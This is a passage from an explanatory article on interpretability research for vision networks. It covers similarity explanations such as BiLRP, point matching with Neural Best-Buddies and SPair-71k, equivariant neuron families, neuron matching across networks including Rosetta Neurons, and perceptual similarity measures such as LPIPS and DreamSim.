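BiLRP made some links that a person would expect, such as between the eyes of two birds or the front ends of two planes. Other results were unexpected. In one pair of photographs, each with a large animal, the similarity came mainly from a small white calf at the side of the first picture. In a cluttered pair, BiLRP did not link the two cats.

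Eberle and colleagues also measured invariance by dividing the average similarity of nearby video frames by that of all frames, much as Goodfellow and colleagues divided local by global firing rates. The ratio rose from 2.30 in an early layer of VGG-16 to 4.00 in the last, which suggests that later layers are more invariant to movement. For a diver turning in the air, BiLRP linked the parts of her body across frames. But for a footballer taking a corner kick, much of the similarity came from the corner flag, which had not moved, and for a golfer it came partly from a small red object in the grass. The ratio is high in part because some things stayed still, so it overstates how invariant the network is to movement.

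*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports more such cases in networks that had learned without category labels. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.) PubMedCLIP, a network for medical images, gave similar vectors to X-rays of patients with COVID-19, but BiLRP traced the similarity to text printed on the images. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, gave similar vectors to two photographs of garbage trucks partly because both had a logo in the corner. Two other networks, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, relied on the truck itself. For pictures of people holding fish, all three general-purpose networks responded to the people and very little to the fish.

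These explanations came from a few image pairs, so Kauffmann and colleagues checked whether the problem was general. They trained simple classifiers on the networks' activation vectors, then tested them on images where the logo or person no longer indicated the category. Adding a logo to every truck picture reduced the accuracy of the CLIP-based classifier from 85.0% to 80.5%. For fish, testing the BarlowTwins-based classifier only on pictures with people in them, with the categories rebalanced, reduced its accuracy from 83.1% to 75.6%. The drops support the BiLRP findings, but most predictions were still correct, so the networks must also have represented a lot of relevant information.

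BiLRP includes every neuron in the layer and shows which regions of one image correspond to which regions of the other, so it is better for explaining why two images have a high overall similarity. Parallel backpropagation is better for explaining why one neuron responds to both images, because it leaves out similarities that do not affect that neuron.

### Matching positions with Neural Best-Buddies

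Instead of computing an overall similarity score, researchers can also compare the activation vectors of single positions, finding the most similar position in one image for each position in the other. *Neural Best-Buddies* (Aberman, Liao and colleagues, 2018) used this to find corresponding points on very different objects, such as a goose and an aeroplane. The paper calls each position a "neuron", but it compares the activations of all of a layer's neurons around that position.

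The nearest neighbour of a position always exists, even when nothing in the other image corresponds to it. A lion's mane has no counterpart on a cat, for example, but some part of the cat will still be the least dissimilar. Aberman and colleagues therefore keep a pair only if each position is the other's nearest neighbour. If the mane's nearest neighbour is the cat's cheek, the cheek's nearest neighbour will probably be the lion's cheek, and the false match disappears. (The same rule can pair neurons instead of positions.)

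They also require both positions to be active. They take the length of the activation vector at each position, rescale these lengths from 0 at the weakest position in the image to 1 at the strongest, and discard any pair in which either value is 0.05 or lower. This removes only the weakest positions. A later step divides the remaining matches into clusters across the image and keeps only the match with the highest total activation in each.

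The search starts in a deep layer of VGG-19, another classifier, and works back through four shallower layers. Deep layers respond to whole parts such as heads and wings but locate them only roughly. Shallow layers give more precise locations, but they respond to simple edges and corners, and an image has many similar edges. Each match in a deep layer therefore limits the search in the next shallower layer to a small window, so the edge of a wing can't match an unrelated edge elsewhere.

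Differences in colour and texture also matter more in the shallow layers. Before comparing two search windows in these layers, the method adjusts each neuron's activations so that their average and spread are the same in both windows. This is similar to centring, but applied locally. It removes the overall difference between, say, white feathers and grey metal, and keeps the spatial variation within each window.

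On a benchmark of objects from the same category, Neural Best-Buddies placed 31.4% of points correctly, compared with 28.3% for the best of five alternatives. There were no correct answers to compare with for objects from different categories, so the researchers asked 30 people to mark corresponding points. People often disagreed with one another, but the method's points matched their choices better than the other methods' points did.

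Even in a deep layer of a network trained to recognise objects, similar shapes can outweigh similar meanings. In one failure, the method matched the outline of a bald man's head to the edges of a dog's ears, but found no match between their noses or mouths.

### How well do newer features match points?

Most recent tests use SPair-71k, a benchmark of 70,958 image pairs from 18 categories, according to *SimpleMatch* (2026). Each pair shows two objects of the same category, with corresponding points marked on both, such as the left eye of two animals. The pairs are drawn from only 1,800 photographs, according to *Do It Yourself* (2025). A program is given a point in one image and has to find the matching point in the other. The usual score, PCK@0.10 (percentage of correct keypoints), counts an answer as correct if its distance from the marked point is less than 10% of the longer side of the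 box around the object. If that side is 300 pixels long, the error must be less than 30 pixels.

Many of the strongest methods use DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. It is not a classifier, so its results show what activation vectors can do, but a classifier's vectors may do worse. The depth of the layer makes a large difference. In *Similarity-Aware Selective State-Space Modeling for Semantic Correspondence* (2025), vectors from DINOv2's first layer scored 3.8% on a small version of the benchmark, those from the sixth layer scored 20.6%, and those from the twelfth and last scored 43.1%.

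Further training on marked points raises the scores much more, but some of the gain applies only to the kinds of points in the training data. To test this, *Jamais Vu* (2025) introduced SPair-U, which marks new points on the SPair-71k images. *MARCO* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method of the same name, which adds small trainable parts to DINOv2, and compared several methods on both benchmarks.

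| Method | Further training on marked points | SPair-71k | SPair-U (new points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | No | 53.9% | 54.9% |
| DINOv2 with an image generator's features | No | 59.9% | 59.4% |
| Geo-SC | Yes | 83.2% | 56.9% |
| *Jamais Vu* | Yes | 82.5% | 62.4% |
| MARCO without its extra training step | Yes | 85.6% | 41.8% |
| MARCO | Yes | 87.2% | 67.5% |

The extra training step uses reliable matches between the marked points as additional training examples. Without it, MARCO does worse on new points than DINOv2 with no further training. A high score on SPair-71k can therefore come from learning the marked points, so studies of what a network already represents should use its original activations.

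Small differences in score between papers mean little. DINOv2 scores 53.9% in the table but 55.6% in *Déjà Vu* (2026), partly because some researchers average over images and others over points. *Déjà Vu* improves existing methods by choosing among several candidate matches based on whether they match back to the original point. This selection step is a looser form of the mutual rule in Neural Best-Buddies, and it raised one strong method's score from 75.5% to 76.3%.

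A correct match can also depend on where a part is in the picture rather than what it is. Wang (2026), in *When Position Favors the Wrong Part*, found that 32% of DINOv2's errors on SPair-71k came from confusing left and right, such as choosing the wrong eye. To study these errors, Wang gave the network a point on one image and two candidates on the other, the correct part and its left-right counterpart.

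Wang then isolated the portion of each activation vector that changes under reflection by running an image and its mirror image through the network, taking the two vectors for the same point on the object, and halving their difference. With these vectors, DINOv2's accuracy at picking the correct part was 70.7%. But a rule that ignored the image content and picked the candidate at the most similar horizontal position within the object's box reached 70.3%. When the wrong part was on the matching side of the box and the correct one was not, DINOv2's accuracy was 17.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

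Wang centred the vectors by subtracting the average vector at each position in the image, which raised accuracy in these difficult cases to 49.2%. This removed most of the misleading effect of position, but the network still did no better than chance. Accuracy over all cases hardly changed, at 70.3%, so the overall score alone would not have shown the improvement. Subtracting a single average over all positions would not have removed the effect of position, because the unwanted response differs between positions.

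The full activation vectors of the ResNet-50 that Wang tested gave the correct side in only 53.7% of all cases, so they barely distinguish a left part from its right counterpart.

### Locating a similarity does not explain it

A map can show that two birds are similar to a network because of their eyes, but the shared property could be a dark disc, a sharp contrast, a round outline or the fact that both are eyes. A more precise map wouldn't separate these properties, because they are all in the same place. The bald man and the dog are an unusually easy case, because the matched regions have little in common except a curved edge. When both regions contain an eye, readers can easily assume that the network matched them because they are eyes, although the map doesn't show this.

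The location can also be misleading. Vision transformers mix information between patches, so two matching positions may be similar because of something elsewhere in the images. Smoothing and grouping pixels make a map easier to read, but they also hide small details that may be responsible for the similarity.

To identify the property, researchers have to vary it while keeping the rest of the image as similar as possible, for instance by lightening the birds' eyes without changing their shape. Lappe and colleagues suggest showing the highlighted fragments on their own to see whether the brain cells still respond. Either experiment could show what activates a neuron, but not whether a classifier uses that activation.

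The prediction tests described earlier for single neurons could also help check the names people give to shared features. Participants would see several highlighted pairs for one neuron, then choose which of two new images activates it more strongly. If they did no better than participants who saw the same pairs without highlighting, the highlighting would not have helped them predict the neuron's activation.

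## How are different neurons with the same response pattern found?

Neuron 1 of the invented table is not invariant to rotation, but the layer still represents the edges of a rotated picture, because neuron 3 responds to them as neuron 1 responds to the original edges. To find such a match, researchers have to compare different neurons, within one network or between networks.

### Partners within one network

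Two neurons correspond under a transformation *T*, such as a rotation, if one responds to an image as the other responds to the transformed copy. As a correlation over a set of images *x*, the test is

$$r_T(i,j)=\operatorname{corr}_x\big(a_i(x),\;a_j(Tx)\big)$$

where *aᵢ(x)* is the activation of neuron *i* for image *x*, and *Tx* is the transformed image. For neurons 1 and 3 and a rotation of 90 degrees, the correlation is 1, compared with −0.94 over the upright pictures alone. In a convolutional layer, rotating a picture also moves its content, so the comparison has to use each detail's new position in the second activation map.

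When the formula compares a neuron with itself, it tests for invariance, and neuron 4 is invariant. Two different invariant neurons can therefore give a false positive. For example, two neurons that both respond to a sandy colour in any orientation score 1, although neither is a rotated version of the other. To rule this out, researchers can also compute the correlation without the transformation, which should be much lower for neurons that are rotated versions of each other. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so neurons 1 and 2 match neuron 3 equally well.

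*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes many families of such partners in InceptionV1. Equivariance means that transforming the image has the same effect as rearranging the activations, or *f(g·x) = g·f(x)*. Here *f* turns an image *x* into activations, and *g* applies a transformation such as a rotation to the image and swaps neurons in the activations.

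The main example is a family of ten curve detectors, each for a different orientation. If the orientations are evenly spaced, they are 36 degrees apart, so rotating a curve by 36 degrees should move the strongest response to the next neuron. Rotating it by 18 degrees should activate two neighbours about equally, and neither would match the original neuron's response well. A test at a single angle can therefore miss a family. Researchers can instead rotate an image through a full circle and record how every neuron in the family responds, as they did with the curve detectors.

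The angle also matters because a line looks the same after half a turn. A line detector tested only at 180 degrees therefore appears invariant to rotation. The responses of some hatched-texture detectors repeat after only 90 degrees.

Other families differ in colour. Some neurons respond to one hue in the centre of a patch and the opposite hue around it, and versions for different hues occur as late as the seventh or eighth layer. Colour contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and its opposite on the other. Shifting every hue to its opposite affects these detectors in the same way as rotating the picture by 180 degrees, because both swap the two sides. Two detectors with the same hues on opposite sides match under either transformation, so a high correlation doesn't identify a single property that distinguishes them.

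Rotated copies become less common in the middle layers, but mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right, are common there. Copies at different scales are usually in different layers. For example, InceptionV1 has detectors for small circles in early layers and for large circles in later layers, so a search within one layer would not find both.

Some families do not fit the formula. Olah and colleagues count detectors for dog heads with long and short snouts as a family, but no simple operation on pixels lengthens a snout. Testing these detectors would require pairs of images that differ in little besides snout length.

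### Matching weights

A correlation depends on the test images, and two neurons could agree on all of them for different reasons, so the weights provide useful separate evidence. If neurons *a* and *b* have rotated partners *T(a)* and *T(b)*, the connection from *a* to *b* should have the same weight as the one from *T(a)* to *T(b)*. Olah and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Among four curve detectors at 90-degree intervals, each has positive weights from earlier detectors for the same orientation and negative weights from those for the opposite orientation. The spatial arrangement of the weights rotates with the curve.

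Families of this kind also show how a network can build an invariant neuron from neurons that aren't invariant. In the invented table, the activations of neurons 1 and 3 add up to 3, 2 and 5 for the three pictures, whether the pictures are upright or rotated. InceptionV1 similarly combines detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads into one that responds to both.

The evidence that these families exist is stronger than the evidence for how common they are. The researchers found these families by looking through neurons, and they chose some of the published circuits for their clean weights. They report that some families are missing copies and that some copies have slightly different connections. They estimate that the vast majority of features in the early layers belong to a family, but they give no count.

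The researchers also trained a new network whose design forced half of the neurons to have 16 rotated copies. It learned recognisable versions of several neuron families from InceptionV1, including detectors for curves and for the direction of fur. This tested a prediction that could have failed, although the new network classified images very poorly and they judged the resemblance by eye.

Bökman and Kahl's *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* bears on whether such families have to arise. They ask whether a classifier that gives exactly the same scores to every photograph and its mirror image must also be equivariant in each layer. They find cases where it must and cases where it need not, and conjecture that convolutional networks trained to be equivariant will have equivariant layers.

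Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that for a large class of equivariant networks, some choice of weights makes the layers equivariant without changing the network's function. The proof assumes that the weights are identifiable, which roughly means that the network's function determines them apart from harmless changes such as reordering neurons. The result makes the families less surprising but does not guarantee them in an ordinary classifier, which is only approximately equivariant. The transformation inside a layer may also mix neurons instead of swapping them one for one.

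Bökman and Kahl relate their conjecture to a stronger one, that separately trained networks become nearly interchangeable once their neurons are put in the right order. A network running on mirrored images can be treated as a second network, so finding mirrored partners is the same problem as matching neurons across two networks.

### Best match and one-to-one assignment

Comparing neurons between networks requires no transformation, because both networks can receive the same images. Li and colleagues trained their four classifiers with the design of AlexNet, an early and influential ImageNet network. The classifiers differed in their random starting weights and reached almost the same accuracy, from 58.65% to 58.84%. They computed the correlation between every neuron in a layer of one network and every neuron in the same layer of another, using all the images in ImageNet's validation set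 and, in convolutional layers, every position. For the first layer, this gives a 96-by-96 table of correlations.

Turning such a table into matched neurons requires a rule. Suppose one network has neurons A, B and C, another has P, Q and R, and the correlations are as follows:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Best-match assignment pairs each neuron in the first network with its most correlated neuron in the second. In an example where the first network has neurons A, B and C and the second has P, Q and R, A and B are both paired with P, and C with Q. One-to-one assignment uses every neuron exactly once and maximises the sum of the correlations. The highest possible sum here is 1.8, which pairs A with P, C with Q, and B with R. B is paired with R, despite a correlation of only 0.2, because its close counterpart P is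 paired with A.

In the real networks, best-match and one-to-one assignment agreed for most first-layer neurons, especially the highly correlated ones. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same content. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, one-to-one assignment has to pair one of the six with an almost unrelated neuron. Best-match assignment is therefore better for testing whether a neuron has any counterpart, and one-to-one assignment is better for testing whether two layers are the same apart from the order of their neurons.

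Even when each neuron was paired with its best match, the correlations within a layer ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. The share of neurons with no match correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. The researchers concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes.

Correlation could have missed pairs of neurons with a nonlinear relationship, so the matching was repeated with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

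They then allowed each neuron to match several neurons instead of just one. They predicted the activation of each neuron in the second network from a weighted sum of the activations of neurons in the first, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. An average of 4.7 neurons was enough for a good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. Many neurons without a single close counterpart therefore seem to correspond to a small group of neurons in the other network.

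In layers three to five, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers could not say why. Poor fitting may have been the cause, because in every layer a small penalty gave a lower prediction error than no penalty. This should not happen if the fit without the penalty had the lowest possible error on the images used to measure it.

### Why a later study found almost no matches

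Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*. They compared pairs of VGG and ResNet classifiers that differed in their random starting weights. In most convolutional layers, very few neurons belonged to any match, and in deep networks almost none did.

Their definition of a match applies to groups of neurons. Each neuron is represented by a vector listing its activations over many images. A group *X* in one network matches a group *Y* in the other if each vector in *X* can be approximated by a weighted sum of the vectors in *Y*, and vice versa. The length of the error vector may be at most a fraction ε of the length of the vector being approximated.

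Matching groups of neurons is in one respect more lenient than pairing single neurons. If one network has a neuron for horizontal edges and one for vertical edges, and the other has two neurons whose activations are the sum and difference of those, no single pair matches perfectly but the groups do. The next layer computes weighted sums anyway, so it can get the same information from either group. Groups of different sizes can also match, so six face neurons in one network can match five in the other.

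In another respect it is much stricter. When a single neuron reproduces another with cosine similarity *c*, the remaining error is √(1 − *c*²) of the list's Euclidean norm. Cosine is the relevant measure, not Pearson correlation, because the method does not centre the lists. A cosine of 0.5 leaves an error of 87%, whereas an ε of 0.5 requires a cosine of at least 0.87 and an ε of 0.1 requires 0.995. Many neurons that pass a similarity threshold of 0.5 would fail this test unless other neurons in the group reduced the remaining error.

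Requiring neurons to predict each other in both directions also removes some that are easy to predict. Wang and colleagues find the largest match by starting with all neurons in both layers. They repeatedly delete any neuron that the other network's remaining neurons cannot reproduce, until none are left to delete. Suppose one network has a single neuron A, the other has P and Q, and A's activation is always the sum of theirs. P and Q together predict A perfectly, but A alone cannot reproduce either of them, so the procedure deletes both. No neurons remain to reproduce A, so it is deleted too, and the score is zero. Under the sparse prediction method of Li and colleagues, A would count as fully explained.

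The two studies also agree more than their conclusions suggest. If 92% of the neurons in AlexNet's fourth layer have no counterpart above 0.5, it's not surprising that a stricter test finds almost no matches in the middle of a deeper network. The studies conflict most clearly over the first layers, where Li and colleagues found nearly perfect single pairs and Wang and colleagues found few small matching groups. Different criteria probably explain most of this conflict, but differences in network architecture may have contributed.

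Wang and colleagues found higher similarity close to the input and sometimes close to the output, but they did not take it as a sign of shared features. Early layers apply small filters to the same pixels, so the networks can differ less there. Layers near the output must be similar if both networks give the right answers. In a VGG network with relatively low accuracy on ImageNet, the last layers were not similar. They did not settle whether the networks had learned different representations or the similarity measure was unsuitable.

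### Rosetta neurons

*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite approach. Instead of asking how much of a layer has a match, it looks for the neurons that match best across very different networks. The name refers to the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same text in three scripts. The study covers eight networks, including a ResNet-50 classifier, CLIP, networks trained without labels, and three image generators of a type called a generative adversarial network (GAN). The matching works as follows:

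1. Generate 1,600 images with a GAN and record the activations of its neurons while it makes each picture.
2. Run the pictures through another network, such as the classifier, and record its activations.
3. For each pair of neurons, one from each network, resize the smaller activation map to fit the larger and compute the Pearson correlation over all images and positions. The two neurons can come from any layer.
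4. Keep a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five most correlated neurons. This is a looser version of the mutual nearest-neighbour rule in Neural Best-Buddies.
5. Repeat for the other networks with the same GAN. If a GAN neuron has a partner in every network, all of these neurons form one match.

Counting each position separately, instead of averaging over positions, can greatly change the correlation between two neurons. Suppose one neuron responds to dogs' heads, another to dogs' tails, and both output zero for pictures without dogs. If each picture has only two positions, the neurons' activation maps for a dog might be (4, 0) and (0, 4). Across one dog picture and one picture without a dog, averaging over positions gives a correlation of 1, which would match the two neurons even though they detect different features. Counting every position separately gives a correlation of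 −0.33.

In the earlier table of correlations, a rule that matches two neurons only if each is the other's single nearest neighbour would keep A with P and C with Q. It would drop B and R, because R's nearest neighbour is B, but B's is P. The rule uses only rank, so it sets no minimum correlation. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.2 still match if neither has a higher correlation with another candidate.

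Some neurons in the GAN were near-duplicates, so the researchers grouped them, which typically left around 50 shared concepts for a set of images. For pictures of tench, a fish that people often hold up for the camera, the concepts included the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, and contours, shading and skin tone.

Since one of the matched neurons belongs to an image generator, researchers can also make new pictures for it. They adjust the generator's input until the neuron's activation map resembles its partner's map for a real photograph. In one match, the neurons seemed from the photograph to respond to a hat, but the generated pictures showed that they responded to the colour red. In other experiments, lowering the target activation of a chosen neuron emptied a beer glass or removed food from a plate. These edits help identify what the generator's neuron represents, but they don't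 test whether the classifier uses its matching neuron to choose a category.

Correlated neurons can also respond to a feature that isn't in the image. In one picture of a dog with no tongue showing, the matched neurons in a GAN and DINO-ResNet50 both responded where the tongue would normally be. They may be responding to the surroundings in which tongues usually appear. Agreement between the two networks doesn't rule this out, because both learned from photographs in which tongues and dogs' mouths appear together.

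### How the number of matches changes with size

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* applies the method to much larger networks. Its vision part covers networks with about 80 million to 5 billion weights, or 40,000 to 600,000 neurons. Each comparison pairs an image generator with an image-recognition network of similar size. The generators are one-step diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture. *Rosetta Neurons* had reported failure with diffusion models, which at the time needed many steps. The recognition networks are OpenCLIP models, which are trained in the same way as CLIP, and DINOv2 and Pixio models, which learn without labels. All of these are general vision models rather than ordinary image classifiers.

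For each comparison, the researchers generated 50,000 images, spread evenly over ImageNet's categories, and allowed only the single nearest neighbour instead of five. The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons:

$$|R|=c\,x^{\alpha},\qquad 0.5\lesssim\alpha\lesssim 0.7$$

Here |*R*| is the number of matches, *x* is the average number of neurons in the two networks, and *c* is a constant that depends on the families. With ten times as many neurons, there are only 3 to 5 times as many matches, so the matched share of all neurons falls to between a third and a half of what it was.

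The formula has an *R*² (the share of variation it explains) of about 0.99, but each curve has only three to five points, which a formula with two adjustable numbers can easily fit. In the longer curves, the largest generators also come from a different family, so the effect of size is mixed with that of design. The strongest evidence is that several combinations of families, including some that required a match across three networks, gave exponents in the same range. Language models with up to 30 billion weights also had exponents between 0.5 and 0.7.

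Two null baselines show that the procedure does not produce this growth by itself. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not increase steadily with size. The second baseline used the trained networks but shuffled the image positions for one of them, so the correlations were between responses to unrelated content. This left about 20 to 100 matches, again with no steady growth. A mutual nearest neighbour can therefore arise by chance in a large pool of neurons, but chance does not explain the main result.

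To check whether generated images produce different matches from photographs, the researchers matched OpenCLIP and DINOv2 on both. Generated images gave about 93% as many matches as photographs, and the overlap between the two sets (matches found in both divided by matches found in either) was about 0.8. This implies that roughly 86 of every 100 matches from photographs also appeared with generated images, so most matches do not depend on which kind of image is used.

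The matched neurons also became more selective as networks grew. The researchers showed GPT-5.4, a general-purpose AI model, each neuron's top 20 images with its activation maps and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. The share of matched neurons with a single feature rose with network size, while the share among other neurons fell. As a check, the researchers had GPT-5.4 predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron, and it was right 79% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. Its judgments therefore contain real information, but they leave out weaker responses because they are based on top-activating images.

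### Why the matched share might shrink

The study explains these results with a model of how a network divides limited capacity among features. It ranks features by importance, with the feature at rank *r* having importance *wᵣ* proportional to *r*^(−β), where β is greater than 1. The isolation score *sᵣ* measures how cleanly the best single neuron represents the feature. It is the variance in the neuron's activation that comes from the feature, divided by the variance from everything else. A network with *N* neurons then chooses the scores to solve

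$$\max_{s_r\ge 0}\;\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_r s_r\le\kappa N$$

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a feature more cleanly has diminishing returns. The solution is

$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1\quad\text{for } r<r_0,\qquad s_r=0\quad\text{otherwise.}$$

The cutoff *r*₀ grows in proportion to *N*^(1/β). A feature produces a match if its score exceeds a fixed threshold, and the number of such features grows at the same rate.

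For example, suppose β is 2, the cutoff is 10 and the threshold is 2. The most important feature has a score of 99, the fifth has 3 and the sixth has 1.8, so five features produce matches. Raising the cutoff to 20 gives 11 matches but requires more than four times as many neurons. The top feature's score rises to 399, so its neuron becomes purer. Most of the additional features a larger network represents fall below the threshold and remain in superposition. Each network can mix these features differently, so their neurons have no close counterpart in other networks.

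The number of matches is a weak test of this model because nobody measured β separately, and any exponent below 1 corresponds to some value of β above 1. A better test is the model's prediction that matched neurons become more selective while the rest do not, and the results agree with this prediction. The trend could have other causes, though. In a larger network, a matched pair has to beat more competitors, so the matching rule itself may favour more selective neurons.

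The shrinking share could also come from duplicates. If a larger network has several near-copies of a neuron, a rule that allows only the closest match keeps one and counts the others as unmatched. When a separate test allowed more than one nearest neighbour, the number of pairs rose but the exponents stayed within a narrow range, so duplicates are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Unlike the other networks, DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, showed no steady growth in matches. Its training includes an extra constraint that keeps some statistics of its intermediate activations close to those from earlier in training, and the researchers suspect that this changes how features are spread over neurons. The growth therefore seems to depend on how a network is trained as well as on its size, which is another reason not to assume that ordinary classifiers follow the same curve.

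### Is a single neuron the right unit to match?

A match shows that two neurons' activations rise and fall together over a particular set of images. Aligned inputs and a good null baseline can show that this is not due to chance. A match does not show that the neurons would agree on other images, that the same detail in the picture activates both, or that the networks use them in the same way. A neuron without a match could still be essential to its own network. Li and colleagues proposed removing the poorly matched neurons to see how accuracy changes, but left the experiment for later.

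Matches are also relevant to an old disagreement about whether networks represent each feature with a single neuron (the local view) or with a pattern over many neurons (the distributed view). In the distributed view, one neuron means little by itself.

The best evidence for the local view is that single neurons in different networks match. Some first-layer neurons have a correlation of nearly 1 across networks, and some neurons in a classifier match neurons in an image generator. If only the overall pattern mattered, a network could mix its neurons in endless ways and keep the same information, so networks trained from different random starting points would rarely have the same individual neurons. The rectifier may be part of the reason single neurons match. It acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons of a layer generally changes what the rectifier does.

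Close matches are a minority in most layers, which supports the distributed view. In the first two layers of AlexNet, a few neurons together often predict a neuron that has no close single counterpart. The matched share may also fall as networks grow, as it does in the general vision models. A list of matched neurons could therefore leave out most of what a large network represents.

The results of Wang and colleagues count against both widespread one-to-one matching and the simplest distributed account, in which two networks contain the same information but mix it differently. The group criterion would have detected a match of that kind. Either the networks differ in more than how they mix their features, or they share the important features and differ in many small ones. In the second case, the small differences would greatly reduce the measured similarity, because the criterion requires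 every neuron in a group to be reproducible.

Li and colleagues concluded that AlexNet's first two layers represent some features with single neurons and spread others over a few. The capacity model describes a similar mixture, in which a feature's importance determines whether it is represented mostly by one neuron. Matching single neurons works well for features that are. For features spread over several neurons, the alternative is to match learned directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons.

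## How should similar and dissimilar images be chosen?

The result of a comparison depends partly on which images are chosen. In the invented table, neurons 1 and 3 have nearly opposite activations on upright pictures, but their activations match perfectly when one of them is shown rotated copies. Researchers therefore have to state what makes two images similar before they interpret a score.

### Five criteria and the questions they answer

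| Criterion | A similar pair | Question about a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed copies | A photograph and an altered copy of it | Does the response stay the same under this change? |
| Class label | Two photographs from one category | Does it respond to something common in that category's photographs? |
| Human judgement | Two pictures that people call alike | Does it respond alike to pictures that look alike to people? |
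| Distance in another network | Two pictures with similar vectors in that network | Does its agreement follow the other network's? |
| Distance in the network under study | Two pictures with similar vectors in this network | Which neurons produce a similarity that the network already shows? |

Transformed copies of an image are the most exact option because researchers know what they changed. But these copies only cover changes that a program can make to the pixels.

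Most datasets include class labels, but choosing pairs by label leaves every other property uncontrolled. Photographs of tench often include the person holding the fish, so a neuron that detects hands could respond similarly to both images in many tench pairs. Images of two dog breeds that look almost the same count as dissimilar because ImageNet lists the breeds as separate classes. Training a classifier also pushes images with the same label towards the same scores, so the last layers will give them similar vectors whichever features the network uses.

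How similar people judge two images to be depends on what they have in mind when they compare them. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, give the example of a red circle, which is more similar to a red square if one thinks of colour and to a blue circle if one thinks of shape. To limit this ambiguity, they showed people patches of only 64 by 64 pixels, which direct attention to texture, colour and blur rather than meaning. They also ran a test with a correct answer, in which people saw two patches for one second each and said whether they were the same.

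*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) used whole images. To deal with the ambiguity, it collected several judgements of each question and dropped the questions on which people disagreed. Both solutions narrow what "similar" means, so a study that uses human judgements should report the question people answered and the images it left out.

### LPIPS and DreamSim

Asking people about every pair is slow, so researchers often use an image-similarity model instead. LPIPS and DreamSim, which replaced participants in the automated prediction tests, both use the activations of existing networks.

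LPIPS comes from Zhang and colleagues, who collected 484,000 human judgements. In the main test, people saw an image patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The activations of image classifiers predicted these choices far better than older formulas that work on pixels. Some networks trained without labels did as well as the classifiers, while untrained networks did much worse. A function fitted directly to the judgements didn't generalise well, so Zhang and colleagues kept the existing activations and learned only how much weight to give each neuron.

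*AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, mainly uses the version of LPIPS based on VGG-16, which takes activations from five layers. In the notation used here, the formula that *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) gives for LPIPS is

$$D(x,y)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{P_l}\sum_{p}\big\lVert u_l\odot\big(\hat a_{l,p}(x)-\hat a_{l,p}(y)\big)\big\rVert^2$$

Here *x* and *y* are the two images, *â* is the activation vector at position *p* of layer *l*, scaled to length 1, *uₗ* holds the learned weights for the neurons in that layer, and *Pₗ* is the number of positions. The formula compares each position only with the same position in the other image, so LPIPS is sensitive to movement.

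DreamSim is for larger differences, such as pose, layout or the number of objects. Fu and colleagues used an image generator to make 100,000 sets of three pictures, each set showing one category. People chose which of two pictures was more similar to the third, and Fu and colleagues kept only the 20,019 sets with at least six unanimous answers. DreamSim joins each image's vectors from three networks (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP) into one vector and measures the cosine distance between images. Without further training, the combination agreed with people on 90.8% of the test sets. After Fu and colleagues adjusted a small part of the networks using the human judgements, it agreed on 96.16%. This figure does not cover pictures that people disagree about, because those sets had been removed.

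DreamSim is more sensitive to some image changes than others, which matters when choosing pairs. Mirroring the reference image changed its decisions less than any other alteration, including removing colour or shading. Replacing the foreground with noise affected its decisions more than replacing the background. DreamSim is therefore a poor choice for matching images when the neuron under study responds to dog snouts facing left, since it may treat a snout facing right as nearly the same image.

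The training on human judgements improved agreement with judgements of Zhang and colleagues' patches but reduced it on THINGS, a dataset of judgements about categories, where a typical question is whether a kitchen is more like a giraffe or a beach. No single distance captures what "similar" means in every study. LPIPS suits pairs that should match in fine detail and DreamSim suits pairs that should match in overall appearance, but neither can show that two pictures have the same meaning.

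Both also depend on the classifier more than they seem to. LPIPS often computes distances from the activations of VGG-16 or AlexNet, so if a study examines the same network, its measure of image similarity comes from the network being studied.

### Why the network's own distance is circular

If image pairs are chosen because they have the highest cosine similarity in a layer, finding that the layer's neurons respond alike to both images is circular, since the cosine can only be high if the strongly active neurons largely agree. The same finding would appear in an untrained network, because a thousand images form 499,500 pairs, and some of those will have unusually similar vectors in any network.

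Choosing pairs by their activations in an earlier layer and testing them in a later one does little to avoid circularity, because the network computes the later activations from the earlier ones. Using a single neuron's top-activating images is also circular. They all activate that neuron strongly by definition, so their agreement on it is not evidence of anything.

The network's own distance is still useful for finding candidates. Lappe and colleagues used a weighted form of it to match each object with a body, then examined which features the two shared. The matching ensured that the pairs were similar by this measure, but it didn't determine which features they would share. Features found this way are hypotheses, which researchers need to test on images chosen by another criterion.

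### Bird or water? A two-by-two design

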